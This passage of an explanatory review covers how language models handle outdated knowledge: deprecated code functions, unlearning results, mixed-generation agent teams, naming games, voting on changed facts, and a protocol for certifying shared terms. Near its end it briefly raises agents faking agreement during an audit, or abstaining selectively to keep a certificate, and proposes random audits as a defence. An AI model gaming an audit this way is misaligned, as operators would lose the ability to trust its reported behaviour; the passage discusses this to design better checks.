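which is about 0.6% too low at x = 20. The program ran without an error message and returned a wrong number. Only a test with a tolerance of 0.001% exposed the mistake. Misra and colleagues suggest multiplying the result by 1 − 1/(8x), but the sign is wrong. The true first correction is 1 + 1/(8x), and it would still leave an error of about 0.02%. Checking the installed library for the function's name would have been simpler than either the search or the mathematics.

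Operators can also correct code after the model has written it. ReplaceAPI, a method from Wang and colleagues' study, checks the output against a list of deprecated functions and their replacements. When it finds a deprecated function, it inserts the replacement, discards the text that followed and has the model continue from there. Misra and colleagues describe its success rate as high. Each correction requires another call to the model, which slows down a tool that completes code as a programmer types. The list covers only known changes, and a replacement that works in one release may not exist in an older one.

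### Changing the weights

Model editing and unlearning are meant to change a model so that it no longer writes outdated code. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) compared one editing method with eight unlearning methods on three small coding models. For each model, they collected places in real code where it had produced a deprecated function in at least one of five attempts. The editing method, AdaLoRA-L, trains the model to write a specified replacement, while the unlearning methods only make the deprecated function less likely.

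These results are for Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 3 billion weights. The last column gives the share of problems it solved on HumanEval, a general programming test.

| Method | Attempts with the deprecated function | Attempts with its replacement | General problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| Unlearning by gradient difference | 5.4% | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Unlearning by random labels | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
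| Editing with AdaLoRA-L | 0.8% | 88.0% | 4.3% |

Editing came closest to the intended replacement but ruined the model for other work. Training on random labels removed the deprecated functions by destroying nearly all of the model's ability to program. Gradient difference was the best compromise. It trains the model away from completions that use the deprecated function and toward other completions the model had already produced for the same code.

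Gradient difference also had side effects. After the training, only 37% of the other functions that the model had originally used in the same places appeared again in five new attempts. Some of this change is due to chance, because a model without this training would also vary between two sets of attempts. Liu and colleagues also found that unlearning worked less well for functions deprecated after a model's cut-off than for those deprecated before it.

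Both approaches require training and retesting each model for every batch of changes. They also assume that the deprecated function is wrong everywhere. If a project requires a release that lacks the replacement, a model that has unlearned the old function will work on it less well. For an agent that works on many projects, documentation for the installed release and the ability to run the code are therefore the better first choice. Unlearning makes more sense for a small model that serves a single, up-to-date codebase.

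### Terms that no program can check

The error rates from these studies don't apply to a term like "large transfer". Library functions change often, and a single wrong argument can stop a program, whereas a person reading a bank's report may overlook a slightly outdated word or guess what it means. But outdated code often produces an error message that an agent can use. An agent that applies last year's limit for a "large" transfer gets no error message, because the payment goes through.

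For ordinary terms, a written definition in the context could serve the purpose that documentation serves for software. The LibEvoBench results suggest that the definition should be spelled out. Telling a model to use "large" as in the bank's 2026 policy may achieve little unless the instruction also gives the limit of 5,000 euros, even if the policy was in the model's training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that models could repeat a stated year without adjusting their verb tenses also supports this. It remains a prediction, since none of the software studies tested ordinary terms.

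A function that keeps its name but behaves differently is the closest parallel to a word whose threshold has changed. Misra and colleagues found few such changes, which made them the rarest kind in the benchmark. Models solved roughly 55% to 65% of the problems about them at the first attempt, compared with 25% to 50% of the problems about new features. The problems named the release and described the desired result in detail, whereas a message such as "Hold every large transfer" does neither.

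## What happens when models of different generations work together?

Customers can build teams of agents from models of different generations. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023 and GPT-5.6 Sol's in February 2026, 28 months later. Liu was still using GPT-4o in June 2026, and *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't recall an open model such as Llama 3.1 from people who have downloaded the weights. Some operators may mix generations on purpose, as Sheng and Lu did when they sent the riskiest requests back to an older version. The number of working teams that mix generations is unknown.

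The most direct experiment would pair models with different cut-off dates on tasks involving facts, names or thresholds that changed between those dates. Such experiments are hard to find. The studies below cover other kinds of mixed teams, people paired with models, and copies of a single model, so they are only indirect evidence about how models of different generations work together.

### The nearest experiments

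*TeamTR* (2026) describes replacing a Qwen2.5 agent with a Qwen3 agent in a team whose members share one context. This can be easier than switching to another model family because the two generations largely share a chat format and a tokeniser. Mismatches still arose from system prompts, message templates, the format of tool calls and the tags that Qwen3 puts around its reasoning. The researchers gave all agents the same system prompt and turned off the reasoning tags. They then fine-tuned the new agent on the old agent's outputs for 500 contexts from the old team's work, until the two models' token probabilities differed by less than a set limit.

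That procedure helps the new agent fit in by making it answer like its predecessor. If some of the 500 contexts mentioned Corvane, the new agent might learn to treat it as a courier firm again.

In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) ran networks of 100 models that passed answers to one another. One of their three sets of questions covered changed facts, drawn from updates to Wikipedia articles. The models had different documents, but the researchers don't describe them as having different cut-off dates, and one network consisted of 100 copies of Llama 3 8B. Across the study, more models ended up with the true answer when the most influential ones had the correct documents.

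Mixing models seems in itself to make them work together modestly less well. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), six mixed teams scored an average of 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than the same models did in teams of identical copies. The mixed teams mostly did better on the basic tasks, and five of the six scored within 0.8 points of their baseline overall. One of the six combined three sizes of Gemma, so a difference in size may be enough to cause some loss. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that the odds of a dispute about facts, such as what a grid cell contained, were about a third lower for two copies of one model than for two different models. That estimate rests on 53 pairings and may depend heavily on a few of them.

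Models also disagree about terms for reasons unrelated to their age. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different developers score 1,946 company earnings calls on qualities such as "uncertainty", using the same definitions and instructions. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.23 for the share of specific words, although the prompt told the models exactly what to count. Models may be bad at counting words in a text of about 3,900 words, so the low correlation is weak evidence that written definitions fail to produce agreement. About a third of the variation in scores came from some models consistently scoring higher than others.

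An experiment on mixed generations would need to compare them against two different models with the same training cut-off date. Without that comparison, ordinary disagreement between models would look like an effect of the age gap.

### Agreeing on a name with one partner

In Britain people drive on the left because everyone else does, and the right would work equally well. The philosopher David Lewis called such a regularity a convention. Each person follows it because she expects the others to, and prefers to follow it if they do. Lewis extended this account to language. English speakers call a dog a "dog", but another sound would have worked if everybody had used it.

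Two partners can also settle on a name that only they use, such as "bluebin" for a temporary folder. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) calls this a conceptual pact and reserves "convention" for a lasting practice of a whole community.

Psychologists use reference games to study how pacts form. Two players see the same set of abstract figures, often made of triangles and squares. One player, the director, describes a marked figure, and the other must pick it out. The same figures return in later rounds. Human players may at first describe a figure as a dancer with a diamond-shaped head and one arm raised, and by the end call it "leaping dancer".

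*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs. Each pair played 50 rounds in five blocks, taking turns as director.

| Pair | Correct choices in the first block | Correct choices near the end | Words per description near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
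| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, while GPT-5 relied much more on geometry. In mixed pairs, people often proposed short names that GPT-5 didn't adopt. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages were then about as short as people's. The mixed pairs made more correct choices than before, but they still made fewer than pairs of people did and reused fewer of each other's words. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners also need to tend to interpret descriptions in similar ways.

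People differ from GPT-5 far more than GPT-5 differs from its predecessor, so the pairs of a person and GPT-5 probably exaggerate the difficulty that two generations would have. The pairs of copies understate it because the copies share every tendency. The results don't show where a mixed-generation pair would fall between these extremes.

Wang and colleagues asked whether two copies of GPT-5 develop their shared wording together. They compared the wording of real partners with that of "pseudo-pairs", which match a round from one pair with a similar round about the same figure from another pair. Players in a pseudo-pair both know the figure but have never communicated with each other. If partners develop names together, real pairs should share more wording than pseudo-pairs.

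Human pairs shared more wording than human pseudo-pairs, and the difference grew as they played. GPT-5 pairs shared almost all their wording, but so did GPT-5 pseudo-pairs. The GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 95% of rounds and used about 129 words per round, compared with 21 for people. They didn't need to agree on names, because any copy of GPT-5 would have described the figure in nearly the same way.

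This is hard to reconcile with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose GPT-5 pairs improved from 56% to 99% and so must have learned something during the game. Wang and colleagues let the model reason much more before each message, which may explain why their pairs did well without such learning. Jones and colleagues also don't report a comparison with pseudo-pairs, so any copy of GPT-5 may have chosen the same wording that their pairs reused.

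An older and a newer model would share less of this ready-made wording. They could make up for it by agreeing on names as they work, but current models do little of this unprompted. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) found that several leading models did not develop shorter names in a text-only reference game. After further training on examples from television scripts, open models shortened their messages by up to 26%.

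Long messages may be safer between models of different generations, though, because a description like "the insurer that took over the courier's name" depends less on what each model learned in training than the name "Corvane" does.

### How a group settles on one name

When more than two agents need a name, the result can depend on who talks to whom first. Researchers study this with the naming game. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, give these rules for its standard form:

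1. Each agent keeps a list of names for one object. An agent with an empty list invents a name.
2. At each step, chance picks a speaker and a listener, and the speaker uses a random name from its list.
3. If the listener's list contains that name, both agents delete all their other names.
4. If it doesn't, the listener adds the name.

Suppose one agent calls a folder "bluebin", a second calls it "tempbox", and a third has only "bluebin" on its list of names. The first two each send the third agent one message using their name for the folder. If "bluebin" arrives first, it matches, and "tempbox" then joins the list, so the third agent ends with both names. If "tempbox" arrives first, it joins the list, but the match on "bluebin" then deletes it. The same two messages produce different lists depending on their order, which is path-dependence in Page's strict sense.

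The difference can spread when an agent with both names says "tempbox" to the second agent, finds a match, and drops "bluebin". Once every agent's list has the same single name, no further exchange under these rules can replace that name, even if another would have been clearer.

De Nobili and colleagues replaced the listener's check with a yes-or-no answer from a language model, and ran groups of up to 150 copies of one small model. With very random output, Llama 3.1 8B at first accepted up to half of the names that were not on its list. Phi-3 failed to confirm between 25% and 70% of the names that were on its list, depending on how random its output was. Phi-3 may have seemed cautious because the prompt asked whether to *add* the name to the list, and "no" is a sensible answer if the name is already there. The researchers write that the groups always reached agreement, but in their results,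 Phi-3 groups with the least random output never settled on one name during the simulation.

Chance events early on also matter less when a model already prefers one of the words. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents, using choice probabilities taken from four models. Each group used a single model and two competing words, and each agent remembered its last five exchanges. Groups always reached agreement in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. In 40 of those 42, the same word won most runs regardless of the group's size or network of contacts.

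One exception was GPT-4o with "she" and "he". Among 1,000 agents that could all meet one another, "she" won 95% of runs. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs. The word pairs came from a test of social stereotypes, where models may have unusually strong preferences. With neutral invented words like "bluebin" and "tempbox", the outcome probably depends more on chance.

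Passaro and colleagues also measured how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an established word. These agents always use the other word. In a network of 10,000 agents with very unequal numbers of contacts, the median threshold was 3% if the stubborn agents had the most contacts, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest.

An older agent is stubborn in a similar way if its weights make it return to the old use of "Corvane" in every new conversation. A few such agents could have a large influence if they were at the centre of a network, for instance if they assigned tasks to all the others. The comparison is limited because an older agent can follow a correction in its context, which the simulated agents could not do. The simulated agents also gained nothing by choosing one word over the other, whereas paying the wrong firm loses money.

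### A vote on a changed fact

Operators sometimes run several agents on one question and take the majority answer. This works well if each agent is more often right than wrong and the agents err independently. Older agents may fail both conditions when the question is about a fact that changed recently.

Suppose five agents vote on who heads procurement. Three are older and each is right with probability 0.2, perhaps because a search sometimes turns up the new name. Two are newer and each is right with probability 0.9. If they judge independently, at least three are right in these cases:

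- both newer agents and at least one older one: 0.9² × (1 − 0.8³) ≈ 0.395
- one newer agent and at least two older ones: 0.18 × 0.104 ≈ 0.019
- all three older agents and neither newer one: 0.01 × 0.008 ≈ 0.0001

The total is about 41%. The operator would do far better to ask one newer agent, which is right 90% of the time.

The result also depends on how the wrong votes are distributed. If the agent with the most votes for its answer wins, even without a majority, the same accuracy figures give very different results:

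| How the agents err | Chance that the right name gets the most votes |
|---|---|
| The three older agents are always right or wrong together, and all wrong votes name the same person | 20% |
| All five err independently, and all wrong votes name the same person | 41% |
| All five err independently, and no two wrong votes name the same person | 90% |

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes stale recall, in which a model names a past holder of a post, from confabulation, in which it names someone who never held it. Invented names would often differ, splitting the vote for wrong answers. With stale recall, older agents with similar cut-off dates would tend to name the same predecessor, so the first two rows of the table are more realistic. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites research in which the errors of different language models were more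 than 60% correlated.

Giving each newer agent two votes would raise the 41% to about 83%, which is still less than one newer agent achieves alone. It could also do harm on other questions, because Sheng and Lu found that a newer version can fail questions that the older one answered correctly. Extra votes for newer models make sense mainly for facts that are likely to have changed since the older models' cut-off.

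### What discussion and dates can add

The agents could also discuss the question before they vote. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* cites two theoretical results that give little reason to expect this to help much. Under one model of how agents form beliefs, debate among agents with identical inputs is a martingale, which means that another round doesn't change their expected accuracy. According to the other result, a discussion with no outside input can pass on or lose the information about the truth that the agents started with, but can't add to it.

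Neither result rules out a benefit from mixing generations. The newer agents have information that the older ones lack, so the group could reach the right answer if that information were not lost during the discussion.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer with 500 successful ones. The groups had agreed too early in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. Many failures emerged in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce the failure rate, and the larger teams more often rejected a correct minority's answer. Two newer agents working with three older ones would be such a minority if they alone had the correct answer.

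Giving the agents a search tool helped much more, reducing failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The tests used open models and didn't involve changed facts. Still, a search adds information from outside the group, which the theory suggests discussion alone cannot do.

Agreement can also mislead when every agent in the group is out of date. If five older agents all name the former head of procurement as the current one, their unanimous answer is wrong. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) calls this stale consensus and recommends recording when each agent observed or retrieved its information. An answer from a model's weights has no retrieval date, but an operator could label it with the model's effective cut-off. Five answers labelled "2024 or earlier" would then count for much less than one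 entry from this month's staff directory.

However, an agent that always trusts the claim with the latest date can be wrong. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) tests this with 122 facts from agents' stored memories, adding a false version of each dated 30 days later. An agent that judges by date alone will always choose the false version. The operator therefore needs to know where a claim came from as well as its date.

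### Can the newer agent adapt?

A newer model has usually trained on much of the text that shaped older usage, along with later text. Its training data may therefore show that Corvane used to be a courier, while the older model's data ends before Corvane became an insurer. In principle, this lets the newer model do most of the adapting.

Underwood and colleagues tested a much harder version of this skill. They took 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930 and asked models to answer as a particular kind of writer would have, such as an Indian historian in the 1920s. Recent reasoning models scored above 90 out of 100 on questions of knowledge and simple inference. When models had to write a passage or a line of dialogue that suited the period, GPT-5.6 scored highest, at 71.7, while GPT-4o scored 26.0. Real passages from the period average 90 on the same scale.

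The models tended to exaggerate, giving characters in nineteenth-century novels "thee" and "thou" where these didn't belong and making women too pious. They were better at spotting weak answers than at avoiding them. Reasoning models that were shown one of their own poor answers beside a real one chose the real one 71% to 84% of the time. A newer agent might therefore do better if it checked its draft before sending it.

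In this test, the older model was a worse guide to its own period than the newer one. The fine-tuned Talkie-1930 scored 32.9 on the writing tasks, less than half of GPT-5.6's score. The researchers suggest that its fine-tuning left it poor at following complex instructions. A two-year gap also differs from a century-long one, because text from 2024 looks much like text from 2026 and a model has few clues about which usage is older.

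In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told three models to answer as though they knew nothing after a given date. They also tried a longer prompt that asked the model to first state its cut-off and then recall relevant facts with their years. The table shows success rates with the basic prompt, then the longer one.

| Model | Changed facts | Words with changed meanings | Consequences of later events |
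|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% → 80.3% | 68.5% → 68.8% | 39.0% → 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% → 74.3% | 66.8% → 71.1% | 50.5% → 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.7% → 78.8% | 66.6% → 68.3% | 61.6% → 70.2% |

The middle column is the most relevant to shared terms. The models failed to give the earlier meaning about a third of the time, and the longer prompt hardly helped. Recalling dated facts may be less useful here because people rarely record the year a word's meaning changed.

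In the last column, the later knowledge matters only indirectly. A newer agent told to answer as of 2024 might avoid calling Corvane an insurer but still advise against sending a parcel with it. In such cases, asking GPT-4o for ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered its success rate from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that the reasoning leads the model to recall later events.

Deciding what an agent of an earlier date could have known also takes some care. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026), the instructions for judging answers allow a model to mention an event that people had planned or announced by the cut-off, but not to describe it as having happened. An agent answering as of March could say that Ilse Brandt would leave her post in April, if the company had announced it, but not that she had left.

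A newer agent working with an older one has to predict how its partner will read a message. None of these tests measures that, because they test whether a model can answer as of an earlier date, which the newer agent rarely has to do in a team. The newer agent would also need to know its partner's cut-off date. Pęzik and colleagues found that models often misreport their own cut-offs, so the operator should supply the date. The newer agent could then write "Corvane, the insurer (not the former courier firm)", and ask which firm the partner means when it mentions Corvane.

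### What message formats leave open

Standard message formats for agents could in principle prevent some of these misunderstandings by fixing what terms mean. Around the turn of the century, a standards body for software agents developed a language called FIPA ACL to do this. Each message is labeled with a type of act, such as informing or requesting, and can refer to an ontology, a formal list of terms and the relations between them. Agents that use the same ontology share its definitions, even if they were built at different times.

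Someone has to write those definitions and keep them current. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how responsibility for establishing what terms mean has shifted over three decades. At first it belonged to the platforms that agents ran on, as with FIPA. The Semantic Web, a project to label web data with machine-readable meanings, put the meaning in the data instead, but agreeing on ontologies proved difficult and labelling was expensive. Language models now interpret ordinary text themselves, using what they learned in training. The meaning of a message therefore depends partly on when each model was trained.

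The two best-known current protocols do little to help agents check that they mean the same thing by a term. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), launched in 2024, standardises how agents reach tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, standardises how agents find and message one another. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 protocols, including these two, and found that most support delivery and message structure well but offer little for clarifying or checking meaning. Its example is the request "Book a flight to Springfield". MCP and A2A can ensure that the request arrives in a valid form, but neither has a built-in step in which the receiver asks which Springfield the sender means, so a developer has to add one through prompts or other software.

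Developers can already avoid some ambiguous words within these formats. For example, a tool for holding transfers can require a minimum amount in euros instead of accepting the word "large". If the older agent enters 10,000, the outdated limit is at least visible in the message, and software can compare it with the bank's current policy. But no single number can replace a word like "suspicious", and a valid message doesn't show whether both agents would apply the word to the same transfers.

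## How can two agents check that they use a term alike?

An operator can show both agents the same cases and record whether each applies the term. Comparing their definitions instead would miss many mismatches, because two models can define "harmful" in the same words and still apply it to different questions. Schoenegger and colleagues turned the case-based test into a protocol with a statistical pass mark.

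### Quine's linguist

The idea comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who in 1960 imagined a linguist learning an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit", then asks "Gavagai?" in other situations and notes whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. Quine defined the expression's stimulus meaning, for one speaker at one date, as the stimulations that would prompt assent together with those that would prompt dissent.

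A linguist can study how a speaker uses a word without looking inside the speaker's head. Likewise, an auditor can compare two AI models' use of a term without access to their weights, even if the models come from different vendors.

Quine also described a limit of the method. Suppose a certain fly lives near rabbits. Locals who see the fly above moving grass will assent to "Gavagai?", but the linguist, who knows nothing about the fly, would not yet say "rabbit". Quine thought no experiment could settle whether the fly had become part of the word's meaning or the locals just knew that it lives near rabbits. Similarly, if two agents disagree on whether a bill from the firm Corvane is a delivery cost, they may understand "delivery cost" differently or believe different things about Corvane.

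### From verdicts to a certificate

Suppose an older and a newer agent both sort a company's invoices, and the company wants to know whether they use "delivery cost" alike. The protocol has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a set of events, in this case invoices, and gives each one a public identifier so that others can find it later.
2. The auditor asks each agent whether the term applies to each event. The agent assents, dissents or gives a neutral verdict, and the auditor records the answer in a public ledger.
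3. The auditor counts the events on which at least one agent took a side (n), those on which both did (k), and those on which they took opposite sides (c).
4. From c and k, the auditor calculates u, an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction.
5. The term enters the certified vocabulary if u is no higher than a chosen limit τ and the coverage, k ÷ n, reaches a chosen floor.

The agents then base important decisions only on certified terms. They can still use other terms for exploration and low-stakes messages.

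The bound is necessary because a small sample can make a pair look better than it is. Schoenegger and colleagues use the Wilson upper bound:

u = [p̂ + z²/2k + z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)] ÷ (1 + z²/k),

where p̂ = c ÷ k is the observed rate and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With no contradictions, this simplifies to

u = z² ÷ (k + z²).

If 50 comparisons produce no contradictions, the upper bound on the contradiction rate is 2.706 ÷ 52.706, or 5.13%, which just fails a 5% limit. With 52 comparisons and no contradictions, the bound is 4.95%, which passes. Two contradictions in 100 comparisons give a bound of 5.9%, which fails although the observed rate is 2%.

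Schoenegger and colleagues suggest limits of about 2% to 5% for safety-critical uses and 10% to 20% for exploratory ones. A stricter limit requires more comparisons. If no contradictions appear, a 2% limit requires 133 comparisons and a 10% limit requires 25.

The coverage floor is meant to prevent a term from passing when the two agents rarely judge the same cases. In the simulations the floor was only 10%, so a term would pass if one agent judged 600 invoices, the other judged only 60 of them, and they agreed on those 60. An older agent could therefore abstain on everything newer than its training text and keep a certificate that covers only familiar cases.

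Other people can check a certificate by recalculating it from the ledger, provided nobody can alter the entries unnoticed. Common message formats don't guarantee this. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared five protocols, including MCP and A2A. Only ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, had records that reveal tampering, a property it gets from the blockchain. Operators using the other four would have to build such a ledger themselves.

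### How strong is the guarantee?

Schoenegger and colleagues state that if a term passes at 95% confidence, its true rate of contradiction is within the limit with a probability of at least 95%. This is only approximately right. A term with a true rate of 5% produces no contradictions in 52 independent comparisons with a probability of 0.95⁵² ≈ 6.9%, so terms at the limit pass slightly more often than the stated 5%. The excess is similar at the other sample sizes where one more contradiction becomes acceptable:

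| Contradictions allowed | Comparisons needed for a 5% limit | Chance that a term with a true rate of 5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 87 | 6.4% |
| 2 | 118 | 6.2% |

With 86 comparisons, a single contradiction still fails the term, and the chance falls to 1.2%. Liu and Kott describe this kind of unevenness in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*. For samples of 30, they found that one-sided Wilson bounds are usually somewhat too cautious at the end of the scale that matters here, but every method they compared can be uneven there. The exact Clopper–Pearson bound never falls below its stated confidence level, though it is often more cautious than necessary. It would require 59 comparisons without a contradiction instead of 52, which is a small increase for a guaranteed confidence level.

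A larger problem is that the bound limits how often a bad term passes, not the share of passing terms that are bad. Suppose 80 of 100 terms have a true rate just over 5% and the other 20 have a rate of 1%. After 52 comparisons each, five or six of the bad terms will pass on average, along with about 12 of the good ones. Nearly a third of the passing terms would then exceed the 5% limit. Most of these would be borderline, since a term with a true rate of 10% passes only 0.4% of the time.

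The guarantee also applies to each term separately. If a decision depends on five certified terms, each with a 5% rate of disagreement, the agents could disagree about at least one in up to 25% of cases. Certificates also do not carry over from one pair of agents to another. If the first and second agents contradict each other on 5% of cases, and the second and third do too, the first and third may contradict each other on up to 10%, even if all three decide every case.

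Testing every pair of agents separately would take a lot of work. If all the agents in a group judge the same events, an auditor can compare every pair using one set of verdicts from each agent. Ten agents form 45 pairs, for example, but the auditor needs only ten sets of verdicts.

The protocol also treats words one at a time. Two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk", so an auditor should test the whole expression.

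Finally, the agents have to give their real verdicts. Schoenegger and colleagues thought that agents probably couldn't yet fake agreement during an audit and then use the term differently later, but they did not test this. For more capable agents, they suggested audits at random times and hidden test cases.

### Simulated agents and fine-tuned models

Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the protocol on pairs of simulated agents with six colour terms. Each run used 400 events for the audit and 600 to measure disagreement afterwards, with a 5% limit. Random noise made 5% of verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest.

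| Measure | Identical agents with noise | Moderate drift | High divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, all terms | 2.1% | 7.4% | 40.7% |
| Disagreement, certified terms | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Average number of terms certified | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

When the agents used terms at random, no term passed in 95 of 100 runs. This is the right outcome, but it means the 1.8% comes from only five runs. An average of 0.2 terms over all 100 runs implies that about three to five terms passed in each of those five, presumably because chance had given the agents similar policies.

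The check is cautious enough to reject terms that two agents use alike. Noise alone made identical agents contradict each other on about 2% of events, yet more than a third of their terms failed.

The researchers also fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, to moderate content, giving each copy 150 examples with a different mix of labels. Of the six terms tested, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. On 50 new scenarios, the copies disagreed 5.3% of the time across all six terms and 2.6% of the time across those two.

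That halving is weak evidence. Two terms and 50 scenarios allow at most 100 comparisons, so a pooled rate of 2.6% means one or two contradictions, and one or two more would have cancelled the improvement. The test also used a limit of 6% rather than 5%. "Sensitive" had a 2% contradiction rate in an audit of 120 scenarios, which suggests two contradictions. At a 5% limit and 95% confidence, the term would have passed only if both models had taken a side on at least 118 of the scenarios.

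Losing the other four terms would also make the agents much less useful, because a moderation team would have to describe its most important decisions without "harmful", "misleading", "spam" or "escalate". Both copies came from the same base model, so the test doesn't show how the protocol would work across model generations.

### After the audit, the world changes

Schoenegger and colleagues propose recertification, which means repeating the audit at intervals with new verdicts on recent events. A term that fails loses its certificate. In their simulation, drift began in the tenth of 50 rounds. Without recertification, disagreement on the certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. With it, the vocabulary shrank from 4.4 to 3.5 terms on average, and disagreement returned to about 2%.

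Even at its highest, the average stayed below the 5% limit. If one term drifted while the others remained near 2%, its rate must have reached roughly 13%. An operator should therefore monitor each term's rate as well as the average.

A certificate based on old events provides little information about new ones. Suppose an auditor tests "delivery cost" on 60 invoices from the time when Corvane was a courier. The agents never contradict each other, so the bound on their contradiction rate is 4.3% and the term passes. An insurer then takes over the name, and the older agent keeps classifying Corvane's bills as delivery costs. If these bills make up 15% of current invoices, the agents now contradict each other in 15% of cases, although the certified bound is still 4.3%. The main simulations drew the audit events and the later ones from the same pool, so the results don't show how the protocol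 performs under this kind of change.

Recertification helps only if the new sample is recent enough. If the insurer took over the name a month ago and the auditor draws 60 invoices evenly from the past year, only about 1.25% of the sample will be the insurer's bills. The chance that it contains none is

0.9875⁶⁰ ≈ 47%.

The term would then pass again despite a current contradiction rate of 15%. The auditor could give the latest month its own audit or sample extra recent cases. An auditor who samples extra recent cases has to correct for them when calculating an overall rate. Liu and Kott describe how to adapt the formula by replacing the number of comparisons with an "effective sample size", the size of a simple random sample that would give the same precision.

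Recertification can only remove terms, so Schoenegger and colleagues also outline renegotiation, a way to restore them. The agent with more decided verdicts on a term counts as more entrenched, and its use becomes the reference. If the other agent adopts that use and the pair passes a new audit, the term returns. In the simulation, this raised the average vocabulary from 3.5 to 4.0 terms.

With agents of different generations, this rule could easily preserve the outdated use. An older agent may have more decided verdicts because it has been in service longer. If only verdicts from the joint audit count, both agents have judged the same events, so the rule favors the one that abstains less often. A model that guesses confidently about Corvane would then prevail over one that abstains when uncertain. The newer agent would learn to treat an insurer's bills as delivery costs, and the new audit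 would find no contradictions between the two.

Schoenegger and colleagues call renegotiation a sketch and say that it won't always be desirable. The ledger is a better starting point than the number of verdicts. If every contradiction concerns a Corvane invoice, the agents probably agree about delivery costs but differ about one firm. The operator can check the company register, correct the older agent's context and repeat the audit without asking either agent to change its use of the term.

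The simulated renegotiation measured only agreement, and agents can agree for reasons other than being right. In *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026), simple artificial agents learned Lewis Carroll's nonsense words, such as "slithy", as labels for groups of pictures. Agents that had learned from different examples came to use the words alike, but a comparison with agents that received no feedback showed that the main source of agreement was the frozen image model they all used to process the pictures. Language models trained on overlapping web text may similarly agree because they share the same outdated sources. To test whether a certified use is correct, the auditor needs some cases with answers from outside the agents, such as invoices that an accountant has checked.

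### Identifiers, dates and versions

Operators can also make messages depend less on what each model learned in training. Direct tests of the following measures on agents of different generations are hard to find, so the evidence for them is indirect.

Agents can avoid using different names for the same thing by sharing a single stable identifier for it. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports that agents on a shared analytics platform could call one place in a factory "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area", because the software accepted any text as a name. The paper's experiments used a separate platform, so this observation shows that the problem occurs but doesn't measure how much identifiers help.

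A payment instruction with the insurer's registration number would let the accounting software identify the right firm, whatever the older agent associates with "Corvane". The older agent could still cause an error if it had to supply the number itself, since it might choose the former courier's. The number must also permanently belong to one firm, or it will have the same problem as the name. Identifying a transfer also doesn't determine whether it counts as "large".

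Dates can show which claims may be out of date. Kang and Diponegoro list an official example extension for A2A that adds timestamps. But a message sent today may contain a fact learned two years ago, so the date it was sent can't replace a date for each claim's source.

Dates in the context had limited effects in the tests on office-holders and verb tenses. Software may therefore be more reliable than the receiving agent at comparing the dates and flagging old claims.

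*Mesh Memory Protocol* (Xu, 2026) describes a way to trace claims to their sources. Nobody can change a message after an agent has sent it, and each message has an identifier computed from its content. A message that builds on earlier ones lists their identifiers. If four agents report that Corvane is a courier, an operator can follow these links and may find that all four relied on the same old note. Xu developed the protocol and reports that it runs in three production deployments, which shows that the method is practical but not how many misunderstandings it prevents.

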